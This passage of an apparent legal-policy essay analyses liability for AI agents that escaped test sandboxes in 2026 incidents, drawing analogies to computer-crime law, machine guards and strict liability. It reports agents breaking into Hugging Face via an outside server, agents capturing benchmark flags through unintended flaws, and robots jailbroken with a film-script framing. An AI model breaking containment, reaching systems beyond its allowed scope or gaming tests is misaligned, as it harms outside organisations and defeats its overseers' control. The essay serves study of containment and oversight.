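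The Morris worm is a closer precedent, because it spread without further instructions. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. Morris wanted to demonstrate weak security and designed the program to use little of each machine's capacity. It checked each computer it reached for an existing copy and normally did not make another if it found one. An administrator could have kept the program out by faking a positive result, so Morris had it copy itself anyway one time in seven.

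The worm copied itself far too often, and computers crashed or stopped responding at universities, military sites and medical research centres. Dealing with it cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. With a friend's help, Morris sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late.

A jury convicted Morris of a computer crime. On appeal, in *United States v. Morris* (1991), the defence argued that the prosecution had to prove he intended to cause damage as well as to access the computers. The court held that the statute, as it then stood, required only that he intended to access computers without authorisation, even if the damage was accidental. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) point out in *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's note on the recent incidents, that the conviction stood even though the program had spread without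 further direction from Morris.

In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost control of software that was meant to be running. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, described the failure in an October 2013 order. A technician installing new code on the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges missed one of them, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched that function on.

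When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders but did not record that they had been filled, so it kept sending more. The system made over four million trades in 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Its staff made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

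The SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking a rule that requires brokers with direct market access to have adequate risk controls. Its main criticism was that Knight lacked effective controls between its software and the exchange. Knight had no final check that compared orders with customers' requests before they left the firm. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades collected, which would have caught the error without anyone having to predict it, but the limit was not linked to any system that could halt trading.

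Most of the loss fell on Knight itself, so the case is a limited guide to what an operator owes a stranger. The SEC was also enforcing a specific rule for brokers, whereas no such rule covered the AI tests of 2026. But the careless installation, the unread warnings and the lack of a control on what left the system all resemble failures in those tests.

### Why computer-crime law fits badly

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, asks why the American authorities are not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the law that Morris broke. Schneier (2026) writes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that Morris's worm was also "an experiment that escaped the lab".

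The main difference is intent. Morris wrote a program to enter other people's computers, and it did. Only the damage was unexpected. As far as anyone has shown, nobody at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) observes that if a person had knowingly done what the agents did, it would have been a crime. But an agent can break into a system without any person intending it to.

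Some lawyers look to a clause of the CFAA that covers a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. Cohen and colleagues consider it plausible that a company is reckless if it disables the safeguards on a highly capable model, asks it to exploit software flaws and leaves it any connection to outside networks. Newport relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received warnings of a "breakaway hacking incident", which would help to show that it knew of the risk. But a company that was reckless about the damage would still fall outside the clause if it did not intend the access. The neighbouring clause applies even without recklessness about damage, but it also requires intentional access.

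Cohen and colleagues cite a case in which a court accepted, at an early stage, that a car manufacturer might have had the necessary intent when a remote software update caused unintended damage. That precedent has the same weakness as *Morris*, because the manufacturer meant to reach those cars. The CFAA also allows victims to sue, but only for loss that results from a violation, so a civil claim has the same problem.

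An August 2026 ruling addressed who "accesses" a computer when an agent does the work. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose AI agent shops on Amazon's website for customers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the appeal court read "whoever" in the CFAA to mean a person, not a software tool. The customer had therefore accessed Amazon's computers with the agent's help, and Perplexity had not. The court treated the agent as an instrument of whoever directs it, much as the comparison with testing tools does.

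The ruling came at a preliminary stage and depended on the facts. Perplexity's servers sent instructions to the customer's own computer and never contacted Amazon directly. According to Cooley, the judges left open whether the result would differ for an agent that has more autonomy or communicates more directly with a website's servers. OpenAI ran the agents itself, with no customer involved, so it might well count as the one that accessed Hugging Face. A prosecutor would still have to show that it did so intentionally.

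English law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to secure unauthorised access. The Act also covers people who recklessly impair a computer, but only if they know that what they are doing is unauthorised. The firm therefore asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real harm.

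Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a prosecution would succeed. In Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026), he says the company would have to be "at least reckless", which he explains as being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. Lawyers more often use a less demanding definition of recklessness, which is knowingly taking an unjustified risk. OpenAI's decisions in June look more likely to meet that definition, although prosecutors would still have to prove intentional access.

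Prosecutors may face political pressure to bring charges. Cohen and colleagues report that an executive order of June 2026 tells the Attorney General to prioritise cases in which someone uses AI to access computers illegally. The order cannot change what the statute requires. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their reasons for every decision to weaken a safeguard, because a documented risk assessment can be a defence to a charge of recklessness. Such a record could also hurt the company if it shows that staff identified the danger and accepted it to save time.

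The tool comparison makes a criminal case harder. If the break-in resulted from a bad configuration, nobody intended it, and these offences require intent. Negligence fits the comparison better because it does not require intent to harm. Legal experts in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect civil suits to depend on whether the company took precautions against foreseeable harm. Calo thinks showing that such an incident was foreseeable "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

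### When the tool picks its own targets

A scanner takes a list of addresses and a list of checks, and runs the checks against the addresses. Somebody who reads both lists beforehand knows almost everything the scanner will send, but not always how the target will react, as happened with the robotic arm. An agent gets a goal instead, and may choose the method, the target or both.

ExploitGym had already produced evidence that agents sometimes depart from the method they are given. Each exercise normally points the agent to a particular flaw. According to seldo, in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 of the hidden files that mark success, but only 120 counted because it had reached the other 90 through a different flaw. The benchmark's creators, whom Newport quotes, found the same behavior across models. In some runs, Anthropic's agents went further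 and chose a different target when they could not reach the practice machine.

The word "misconfigured" implies that somebody missed a correct configuration. That fits Anthropic and Irregular, which meant to have a sealed environment and ended up with an open one. It fits AISI poorly, because AISI left the internet open on purpose and its mistake was to underestimate what newer models would do with it. OpenAI's case is in between, since it connected the package store deliberately but did not know about the flaws that let the agents through.

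So an operator that has checked every setting may still not know which targets its agent will choose, and a stray attack can no longer be traced directly to one person's mistake. This weakens the comparison, but it doesn't excuse the operator, who chose a tool that picks its own targets and could have limited what it could reach. Those who favour the comparison reply that such a tool makes technical enforcement of the scope more necessary. Netragard wants limits in the prompt, software that enforces them, and monitoring that ends the run once the agent leaves its task.

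A written scope works fairly well on human testers because they understand its purpose and could go to prison for ignoring it. An agent may not understand that purpose or be deterred by punishment. In Anthropic's re-runs of its incidents, some models responded far more to added clues than others did. A network filter works without the agent's cooperation because it blocks any connection to a destination that is not on the list of permitted destinations.

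Mogull objects that a list of approved actions would have allowed every step the OpenAI models took, because the attack lay in the sequence of steps. This is convincing for a filter between the agents and the package store, since requests to the store were allowed, but less convincing for one between the store and the internet. Hugging Face's reconstruction, which Schneier quotes, shows that the agents took over an outside server and launched the attack from there. A filter that let the store contact only the sites it fetched packages from would probably have blocked the connection to that server, unless the agents had broken the filter as well. The SEC found that Knight lacked an adequate control at the equivalent point, the last point before anything left its system.

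Mogull proposes watching the whole chain of an agent's actions and, for the most capable models, cutting the test network off from the outside entirely, as laboratories isolate dangerous germs. Either would cost more than a filter. Cutting the network off would also rule out tests like AISI's, which depended on a live connection.

Enforcement also depends on someone being able to write the list. The list for a security test is short, and the list for the agent that tidies a company's files can be the folders its account may open. But the agent that entered the Medicare portal was researching a health question, and nobody could have listed in advance every website it might need. Its operator could have forbidden it to bypass a block or open files that were not public, but software cannot check that rule by comparing addresses. Something has to judge whether each request breaks the rule, and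 that judgement can be wrong.

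## The agent as industrial machinery

Safety engineers fit dangerous machines with barriers that protect workers even if a worker is careless or the control system fails. On this comparison, an organisation that runs an AI agent owes outsiders a similar barrier and is at fault for removing it. In machine-safety rules, "operator" means the worker at the controls, so the operator of an agent corresponds to the employer.

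### How maker and employer divide the work

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, requires a machine's maker to assess risks and then reduce them in a fixed order, which the international standard ISO 12100 also sets out. The maker first decides what the machine is for, considers how people might foreseeably misuse it, identifies the hazards, and estimates how likely and how severe an injury would be. It must then design out each hazard or, if that is impossible, reduce it as far as it can. It adds protection, such as guards, against the risks that remain. Finally, it warns users about any risks still left and tells them what training or protective equipment they need. It cannot use a warning label in place of a guard it could have fitted.

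*Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), written for Germany's accident insurers, works through the example of a guillotine that cuts stacks of paper with a hydraulic knife. The designer cannot weaken the knife, because it has to cut, or keep hands away from it entirely, because the worker lines up each stack under the blade by hand. But the designer can close off the other sides of the machine and link its parts so that the clamping bar covers the knife when it is at rest. The controls let the knife fall only when the worker has both hands on buttons away from the blade, and a light curtain stops the cut if anyone else reaches in. Other machines have an *interlock*, which stops the machine when someone opens a guard and prevents it from starting until the guard is closed.

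The employer has to keep these protections working. The American rule on guards, in eCFR's *General requirements for all machines*, requires a guard wherever a machine's working area could injure an employee. The guard must keep every part of the worker's body out of that area during the operating cycle. The rule lists guillotine cutters among the machines that usually need one.

A separate rule from OSHA, the American workplace-safety regulator, covers repairs and any production work that requires someone to remove or bypass a guard. *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* requires the employer to write a procedure, train staff and inspect the procedure at least once a year. The worker doing the repair shuts the machine down, cuts it off from every source of energy and locks each isolating switch. The worker then releases any stored energy and checks that the machine is de-energized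 before starting the repair. Pressing the stop button is not enough, because it does not physically prevent energy from reaching the machine.

When a switch cannot be locked, the employer may use a warning tag instead, but OSHA requires that workers learn that tags "may evoke a false sense of security". The statement in Anthropic's prompt that Claude had no internet access was like a tag on an unlocked switch. The checking step in lockout would have exposed the mistake. The rule also requires an employer and an outside contractor to tell each other their lockout procedures. A similar exchange between Anthropic and Irregular might have cleared up the misunderstanding that left the connection open.

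### Two deaths in Michigan

In January 1979, Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand. A robot that retrieved castings from the same rack hit him from behind and killed him. His family sued the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, over the robot's lack of safeguards, and in 1983 a jury awarded them $10 million.

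Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician at a car-parts plant in Ionia, Michigan, died in July 2015. According to the suit her husband filed in federal court in 2017, she was working in one section of a production line when a robot from the neighbouring section entered hers and crushed her head. He sued several robotics companies and alleged that their safety systems should have kept the robot in its own section. This allegation closely resembles the complaint an outsider might make about an escaped agent.

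Both families brought claims against companies that had supplied the machines. American workers' compensation law pays injured employees and their families fixed benefits without proof of fault, and in return generally stops them from suing the employer. Families therefore sue the maker even if the employer was more careless, so robot cases are a poor guide to how a court would divide the blame between the maker and the operator of an agent. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's employee, so workers' compensation law does not limit what it could claim from OpenAI.

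### How reliable a guard has to be

Interlocks and light curtains can fail too. Designers decide how reliable they must be with the help of another standard, ISO 13849-1, which Hauke and colleagues explain in its 2015 edition. For each safety function, such as stopping the robot when someone opens the gate, the designer answers three questions:

- Would an injury be slight and normally reversible, or serious, meaning irreversible or fatal?
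- Do people enter the danger zone rarely and briefly, or often or for long periods?
- Could a person get out of the way, or is escape scarcely possible?

A branching diagram, the *risk graph*, maps the answers to one of five *performance levels*, from a (the least demanding) to e. Each level corresponds to a range for the average hourly probability that the safety function will fail dangerously.

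Suppose a worker enters a robot cell every ten minutes to load parts. The arm could kill the worker, so the potential injury is serious. The standard counts the entries as frequent because they happen more than once every 15 minutes. If the arm also moves too fast to dodge, the interlock on the gate must reach level e, which means a probability of dangerous failure below one in ten million per hour. A thousand such cells running day and night would average fewer than one dangerous failure a year between them.

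The table gives the results for any machine that can cause serious injury.

| Entry to the danger zone | Chance of getting clear | Required level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and brief | Possible | c | 1 to under 3 in a million |
| Rare and brief | Scarcely possible | d | 1 in 10 million to under 1 in a million |
| Frequent or long | Possible | d | 1 in 10 million to under 1 in a million |
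| Frequent or long | Scarcely possible | e | 1 in 100 million to under 1 in 10 million |

Twenty entries a shift would fall below the threshold of one every 15 minutes. The exposure would still count as frequent if the worker spent more than 24 minutes of the shift inside, because the standard also sets a limit of one twentieth of the machine's running time.

The risk graph has no question about how much the machine decides for itself. An arm that follows a fixed program and an arm that has learned its movements need equally reliable interlocks if they are equally dangerous to people nearby. The designer also answers the questions as if the safety function did not exist. Hauke and colleagues add that the designer should not count on the control system to give people time to escape, because the control system may be what has failed. An AI developer following this method would choose containment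 assuming that the model will misbehave, however well its training seems to have gone.

The standard lets a designer go down one level if a dangerous event is unlikely, for instance because similar machines have had few accidents. Hauke and colleagues do not allow this reduction for the paper guillotine. Similar guillotines have a good record, but they also have level e safeguards, so the record does not show that weaker ones would be enough. Similarly, if a model has caused no trouble with its classifiers on, its record is little evidence of how much containment it needs with them off.

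The three questions carry over to agents fairly easily, although the harm is more often to data than to bodies. For example, a company that doesn't know a test is happening has little chance of avoiding harm. The failure rates carry over badly because they describe random faults, such as a switch wearing out. The standard deals separately with *systematic failures*, which come from errors in specification, design or use. Hauke and colleagues warn that excellent failure figures are worthless if the designers have overlooked something fundamental. The containment failures in 2026 were systematic, since they came from errors in how people designed or set up the tests. Unlike a switch wearing out, a filter may fail sooner if the agent probing it is more skilful, because an agent can search for such errors.

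Machine designers do have experience with workers who look for ways round a guard that slows them down. The current edition of the standard (ISO, 2023) has a clause on "minimizing motivation to defeat safety functions". Operators can likewise avoid giving agents tasks that are or seem impossible within the permitted limits, such as some that OpenAI and AISI set. An agent trained to persist has a strong incentive to get round limits that prevent it from completing its task.

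### Running with the guard off

The machinery comparison is useful because nobody has to explain why the machine did what it did. An interlock stops a robot arm whether the worker slipped, the program had a bug or a sensor broke. An employer that removed the interlock could not excuse itself by saying that nobody had predicted that particular movement, and the same would apply to an operator that removed an agent's barriers and was surprised by what the agent did next. American courts often treat breaking a safety rule as negligence, or as evidence of it, towards the people the rule protects. Even without such a rule for AI tests, a court could borrow the reasoning when deciding what a careful operator would have done.

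On this view, turning off the classifiers for a test resembles taking the guard off a press. The developers and AISI reply that they could not measure full capability with the classifiers on.

Machine-safety rules partly support that reply. Engineers sometimes have to run a machine with its guard open to adjust it or find a fault, and the Machinery Regulation allows this on four conditions. The machine must shut off its other operating modes. Its dangerous parts may move only while a person holds a control, and only when the risk is reduced, such as at low speed. Triggering a sensor must not start the machine. If the machine cannot meet all four conditions, the manufacturer must make the area safe in another way. OSHA's lockout rule requires a similar sequence for tests that need power: clearing away tools and people, removing the locks, running the test, then cutting the power and locking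 the machine again.

So the need to measure full capability justifies removing the classifiers, but not running the agent without other safeguards. Cutting the agent off from outsiders' systems corresponds to clearing people from the area around a machine. A run that stops automatically unless a member of staff renews it every hour would be loosely equivalent to a control that someone must hold to keep a machine running.

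AISI has a better reply than the developers, because its agents' use of the live internet was part of what it was measuring. An engineer can measure the force of a press with nobody near it, but it may be impossible to measure how well an agent can use the whole internet to attack a target without giving it internet access. Even so, AISI could have allowed the downloads its agents needed while blocking much of the rest.

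The Machinery Regulation exempts machines specially designed for research and temporary laboratory use, and a laboratory might also cite this exemption. The exemption frees the maker from product-design rules but does not change the separate rules on how employers protect their staff. It is also easier to defend when the danger stays inside the laboratory, as it usually does with an experimental press. The agents' victims were outside the laboratory and did not know an experiment was under way.

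Under the Regulation, emergency stops must back up other safeguards and never replace them. A stop button helps only if someone realises in time that it is needed. By that standard, the kill switch that members of Congress proposed after OpenAI's disclosure would be a sensible addition to containment but should not replace it.

### Why an agent is hard to cage

*AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) explains why cages suit traditional robots. If engineers can map the path of an arm, they can limit the risk with a cage or a laser tripwire. The arm's length and the position of its base determine how far it can reach. A new program may send it somewhere unexpected within that range, but not beyond it.

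An agent's reach depends partly on its permissions, which an operator can list, much as an engineer can measure the reach of a robot arm. It also depends on the network, which is harder to map because any machine the agent can contact may have its own connections, as OpenAI's package store did.

Unlike a robot arm's reach, an agent's reach also depends on its skill. A less capable model might have stayed within OpenAI's boundary because it could not have found the flaws in the store. A boundary that held for last year's model may therefore fail for this year's, even if nobody has changed the boundary. Under the Machinery Regulation, a physical or digital change that the maker did not plan for is a *substantial modification* if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protection. By analogy, putting a stronger model into an old sandbox could count as a substantial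 modification, which would oblige the operator to assess the sandbox again.

An operator who physically disconnects the test network can map almost everything the agent can reach. The comparison with industrial machinery then works almost as well as it does in a factory. But most agents that companies buy are useful because they can access email, files or websites, so disconnecting them would defeat the purpose.

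Robots that run on AI models have a related problem. Barez and colleagues tried to manipulate several of them using only text. The robots refused a direct order to hit someone, but stopped refusing when the researchers presented a request as dialogue for a film script. In one trial, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as good places for a bomb. A model's trained refusals are therefore not a guard in the engineer's sense, because they depend on judgement, which a guard is supposed to make unnecessary.

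Barez concludes that safety should not depend on the AI being right, and proposes a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. The zones resemble the cage, but surround the person instead of the machine. For software, the nearest equivalent is the victim's own security, which stopped the intrusion at Hugging Face. Relying on it would make outsiders provide the protection that the maker and the employer have to provide in a factory.

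Kuntz (2026), in *Who's Liable When Industrial AI Agents Go Wrong?*, argues that generative AI should not control equipment or change safety settings, and that such actions need "deterministic, verifiable code". Kuntz also argues that responsibility for an agent's mistakes rests with "the business". That position favours suppliers, and Kuntz is an executive at one: Augmentir, which sells software for building industrial agents. The advice on code is still sound, but it is easier to apply in a factory, where engineers know which controls can hurt someone, than on an office network, where an ordinary web request may be the start of an attack.

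### Machines that learn and connect

The Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027. An agent that exists only as software is not machinery under the Regulation, because machinery must have at least one moving part. The Regulation is still relevant because it shows how lawmakers have adapted machine safety rules to robots that learn.

The EU Machinery Regulation has special requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. The control system must not let a machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that are foreseeable, at the time of sale, from the machine's intended evolution. The machine must not change its own settings, even while learning, if the change could create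 a danger.

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term plainly covers a robot that keeps learning on the factory floor, but it is less clear whether it covers one that finished learning before the maker sold it. The difference matters for testing because a machine that keeps learning may later behave differently from how it did when an inspector certified it. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embodied AI* that existing robot rules are ill-suited to systems with high autonomy and continuous learning, which challenge the usual methods of testing and assurance.

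The strictest procedure applies to a narrower group. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function, and machines with such systems built in. A camera that has learned to recognise people and stop a robot therefore needs this assessment, but a robot behind an ordinary light curtain does not need it merely because it has learned to stack boxes. This follows the principle in machine safety that the guard must be dependable even if the machine is not. The classifiers on commercial AI models are also learned guards, so by this reasoning they would deserve closer inspection than the models they protect.

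The Regulation also requires that connecting another device to a machine, even remotely, not create a danger, and that the control system withstand foreseeable attacks by outsiders. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, added cybersecurity requirements where an intrusion could affect safety. One part of the standard applies to robot makers and the other to companies that build robots into working cells. The Regulation and the standard mainly protect people near a machine from an intruder who gets into its controls. They were not written for a machine that breaks into someone else's computer, which is much closer to what the agents did.

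Makers of AI-enabled machines were also due to come under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. On 27 July 2026, an amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved machinery to a list of products to which most of the Act does not apply directly. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that this excludes machinery from the Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI. According to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these requirements are to apply by 2 August 2028.

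Trade unionists object to the wait. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a "two-year limbo" and imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, with no record from which the driver or a safety representative could find out why. They want responsibility to stay with those who design, make and deploy the technology rather than pass to the driver.

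Their criticism is partly right. The amending law also postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI in other regulated products to the same date in August 2028, so the delay for machinery is no longer. But the Commission still has to write the machinery requirements, whereas the AI Act's already exist. The Machinery Regulation will require self-evolving machines to record how their software-based safety systems reach decisions, and to keep the data for a year. That record is only for showing a national authority that the machine complies, so it might not help the driver.

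The requirement that a machine stay within its "defined task and movement space" comes closest to what an operator would want from an agent. A fence or mechanical stop can keep a robot within its movement space, but nothing can enforce the limits of a task in the same way, as the Medicare case illustrates. The Regulation makes some allowance for this. If the state of the art does not permit a maker to meet one of the Regulation's safety objectives, the maker must come as close as possible. A worker beside a robot arm would need more than that from a fence, but it may be the most that a maker of learned systems can honestly promise.

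## The agent as a dangerous activity

Some activities remain dangerous no matter how good the safeguards are. The law allows a few of them on condition that whoever carries them out pays for the damage they cause, even after taking every reasonable precaution. Several legal scholars want courts or legislatures to treat the most capable AI the same way. An operator would then have to compensate outsiders for harm its agent caused, however well it had contained and monitored the agent.

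### Reservoirs, balloons and railways

The doctrine began with an English dispute over a reservoir. John Rylands had it built to supply his cotton mill. The builders found five old mineshafts in the bed, but nobody knew the shafts were badly filled or led to Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Water got in in 1860 and again in 1861, and Fletcher had to close the mine.

Rylands had to pay damages even though the courts did not find him at fault. The judge Colin Blackburn held in 1866 that a person who collects on his land anything "likely to do mischief if it escapes" keeps it there at his own risk, and the House of Lords upheld his judgment two years later in *Rylands v Fletcher*. Two other reservoirs had recently burst, killing 78 people in 1853 and 238 in 1864, and UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) suggests that these disasters influenced judges' attitudes.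 English courts have since limited the rule to isolated escapes from land. They also require that the defendant could have foreseen the type of harm, even if not how it would happen.

American courts developed a broader doctrine. Section 520 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which covers civil wrongs, lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is "abnormally dangerous":

- (a) a high degree of risk of some harm to other people, their land or their belongings;
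- (b) the likelihood that any harm will be great;
- (c) the inability to eliminate the risk by reasonable care;
- (d) the extent to which the activity is uncommon;
- (e) the inappropriateness of the activity to the place where it happens;
- (f) the extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

Judge Richard Posner explained the logic of the list with the 1822 case *Guille v. Swan*, which *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor* (Sykes, 2007) recounts. A balloonist crashed in a vegetable garden in New York City, and he had to pay for the vegetables that a crowd trampled when it came to help. Crashes were likely, and this one could have killed someone in the crowd. Balloonists could not yet prevent crashes by being careful. Few people flew balloons, and those who did flew for recreation and could have flown over open country.

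Posner suggested starting with factor (c). If people can prevent an accident by being careful, negligence law already gives them a reason to do so. If they cannot, strict liability gives them a reason to move the activity, do less of it or give it up.

According to net.wars' *The railway and the balloon*, Veronica Paternolli and Ryan Calo contrasted balloons with railways at We Robot, a conference on robotics law and policy. Railways disrupted society far more than balloons did, but they were far more predictable, and railway companies were liable only for negligence. An agent that finds its own way to a goal looks more like the balloon. But Paternolli and Calo also argue that companies that want to be liable only for negligence should use agents to relieve people of tedious chores instead of displacing jobs. Their argument makes the choice of liability rule depend partly on who benefits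 from the technology, as well as on how well anyone can control it.

Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third)*, published in 2010, has a shorter test. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and creates "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. The teaching notes in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* give the example of a farmer burning off straw, where the fires spread to neighbouring land about one time in ten even with all reasonable precautions.

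Blasting passes both parts of the test, because a careful blaster can still send rubble in an unexpected direction and few people blast. Driving fails the second part because a large fraction of the community drives. Courts interpret "common" broadly. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) lists operating a dam, transporting hazardous substances and displaying fireworks among the activities that courts have called common.

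### The case for including advanced AI

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) starts from two points that AI companies acknowledge: their models are getting better at breaking into computer systems, and the safeguards are bound to be imperfect. Advanced AI therefore creates a risk to other people's systems that nobody can fully remove, which is the usual reason for strict liability. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, would make the company hosting a model and the user running it jointly and severally liable, so a victim could recover the whole loss from either. Under a similar rule, the organisations that Anthropic's agents broke into could have claimed their full losses from Anthropic or from Irregular, and the two companies would have had to settle between themselves who was responsible for the misunderstanding.

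Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that courts look at conduct too narrowly in negligence cases. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians or whether the driver needed such a large vehicle. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil expects courts to treat AI cases the same way, asking whether the company skipped some standard precaution but not whether it should have trained or deployed the system at all. Because nobody has solved the problem of making advanced AI safe, a company could follow every best practice and still expose the public to a serious risk.

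The case behind the English rule is also similar, because Rylands did not know about the passages under his reservoir, much as OpenAI did not know about the flaws in its package store. UK Human Rights Blog considers an agent that can conspire with other agents to be plainly "likely to do mischief if it escapes". It still expects English judges to leave the rule as it is, because a victim could sue for negligence over most of the reported incidents. The rule is also hard to apply to agents, because Rylands's water left his land, whereas an agent can do damage through a network connection while the model behind it stays where it was.

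Even supporters do not expect American courts to adopt the idea soon. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Liability for AI Harms*, Weil says that treating part of software development as abnormally dangerous will "seem weird" to judges. Weil has therefore worked on bills in Rhode Island and New York. The bills would make a model's developer strictly liable when an AI system does something that would be a civil wrong if a person did it, provided that no user or intermediary intended or could reasonably have anticipated it. Anat Lior of Drexel University, who also supports strict liability, says in Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that the view is "not popular right now".

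### A security test and an office agent

"Using AI" is too broad to count as a single activity. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) objects to calls for "across-the-board" strict liability, but a court could apply strict liability to some uses and not others. For example, testing an agent's hacking ability with its classifiers off is much more dangerous than having an agent tidy a company's files.

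How risky the test looks under factor (a) depends on how broadly a court defines the activity. AISI's agents took unsanctioned actions against outsiders in about 8 per cent of runs, which is close to the rate for the farmer's fires. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in about one run in 23,500. AISI's figure comes from one test on the open internet, while Anthropic's covers a large and varied set of evaluations, most of which gave the agent no opportunity to break in. Operators have published no comparable figures for office agents, whose mistakes mostly damage the operator's own files.

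Factor (b) also favours strict liability for the test. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took only test answers and some code, just as the balloonist damaged only vegetables, but agents with the same skills could have disabled a hospital's systems. An office agent can usually do no more harm than its account permits, although a company that gives it control of customers' payments makes much greater harm possible.

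Factor (c) is the most difficult for those who favour strict liability. Porcaro calls OpenAI's test a "perfect example" of an ultrahazardous activity but says in the same passage that the test had few safeguards. Such a test shows what can happen without care, but provides little evidence of the risk that remains when care is taken. Posner rejected a similar claim in 1990, in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid*. A railway tank car had leaked about four thousand gallons of a toxic, flammable chemical near Chicago, and the clean-up cost almost $1 million. The trial judge held the shipper strictly liable. Posner reversed the ruling because carelessness had caused the leak, and the danger of a spill from a well-maintained car was negligible.

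Anthropic believes a properly sealed environment would have prevented its incidents, which supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's case is less clear, because its agents escaped through unknown flaws, though a physically disconnected network would have stopped them. AISI's case is the best candidate, because its test needed a live connection and even good filters might have left some risk. On this factor, the office agent is closer to AISI's test than to a sealed one, because it needs a connection to do its job.

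Factor (d), common usage, separates the two uses most clearly. Few organisations test the hacking abilities of unreleased models, while office agents are becoming ordinary business software. Running thousands of tests doesn't help the testers, because the trial judge in *Indiana Harbor* held that common usage depends on how many people take part in an activity. Posner did not address the point.

Factor (e) was written with physical places in mind, but it adapts fairly well to networks. Running a test on a network with a route to the internet, rather than in a disconnected laboratory, is like flying a balloon over a city rather than over open country. An office agent works where the files are, which is the appropriate place for it.

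Under factor (f), the test does better than the balloon flight because governments and the public learn from it how dangerous a new model is, whereas people learned little from the flight. Tidying files mainly benefits the company that owns them, but it also poses little danger.

The office agent therefore falls outside the doctrine under either Restatement, mainly because it is common and its mistakes are seldom grave. The test might fall within it, depending on what a court thinks careful testers could have prevented. The answer may matter little to the victims of 2026, because the more careless an operator was, the less a victim needs strict liability. The doctrine would matter most in a case that has not yet come up, in which an operator seals its environment, verifies the seal, watches the run live and still loses control of the agent.

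### Physical harm, usefulness and common usage

Section 20 covers only physical harm, meaning injury and damage to property. The agents of 2026 mostly copied data, used other people's computers and wasted the owners' time, so Porcaro concedes that the argument is not a "slam-dunk". Porcaro still thinks courts could stretch the doctrine, especially where a cyberattack leads to physical damage. The ping sweep that set a robotic arm swinging shows how easily that can happen. State legislatures could also remove this limit.

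Negligence law has a similar weakness, since courts sometimes restrict claims for purely financial loss. Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School, who defends negligence as the main rule for AI developers, proposes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts allow claims for economic harm when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. An agent that steals credentials to break into a company fits that description, so Hugging Face might do better under a reformed negligence rule than under the existing rule on dangerous activities.

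Calo expects American courts to refuse strict liability for AI makers if they see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. This prediction is plausible, but usefulness cannot be the whole test, because blasters are strictly liable even though blasting is indispensable for tunnels and mines. The newer Restatement also offers less support for the argument. *Robust Rationales, Slender Doctrines* (2009) quotes a 2005 draft as stating that an activity's value "is not a direct factor", and the final test in section 20 does not mention value.

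The requirement that an activity be uncommon may eventually defeat a strict liability claim. Ramakrishnan expects more developers, including foreign ones, to learn to build models with dangerous capabilities. If that made the activity common, strict liability would protect the first victims but not the larger number who came later.

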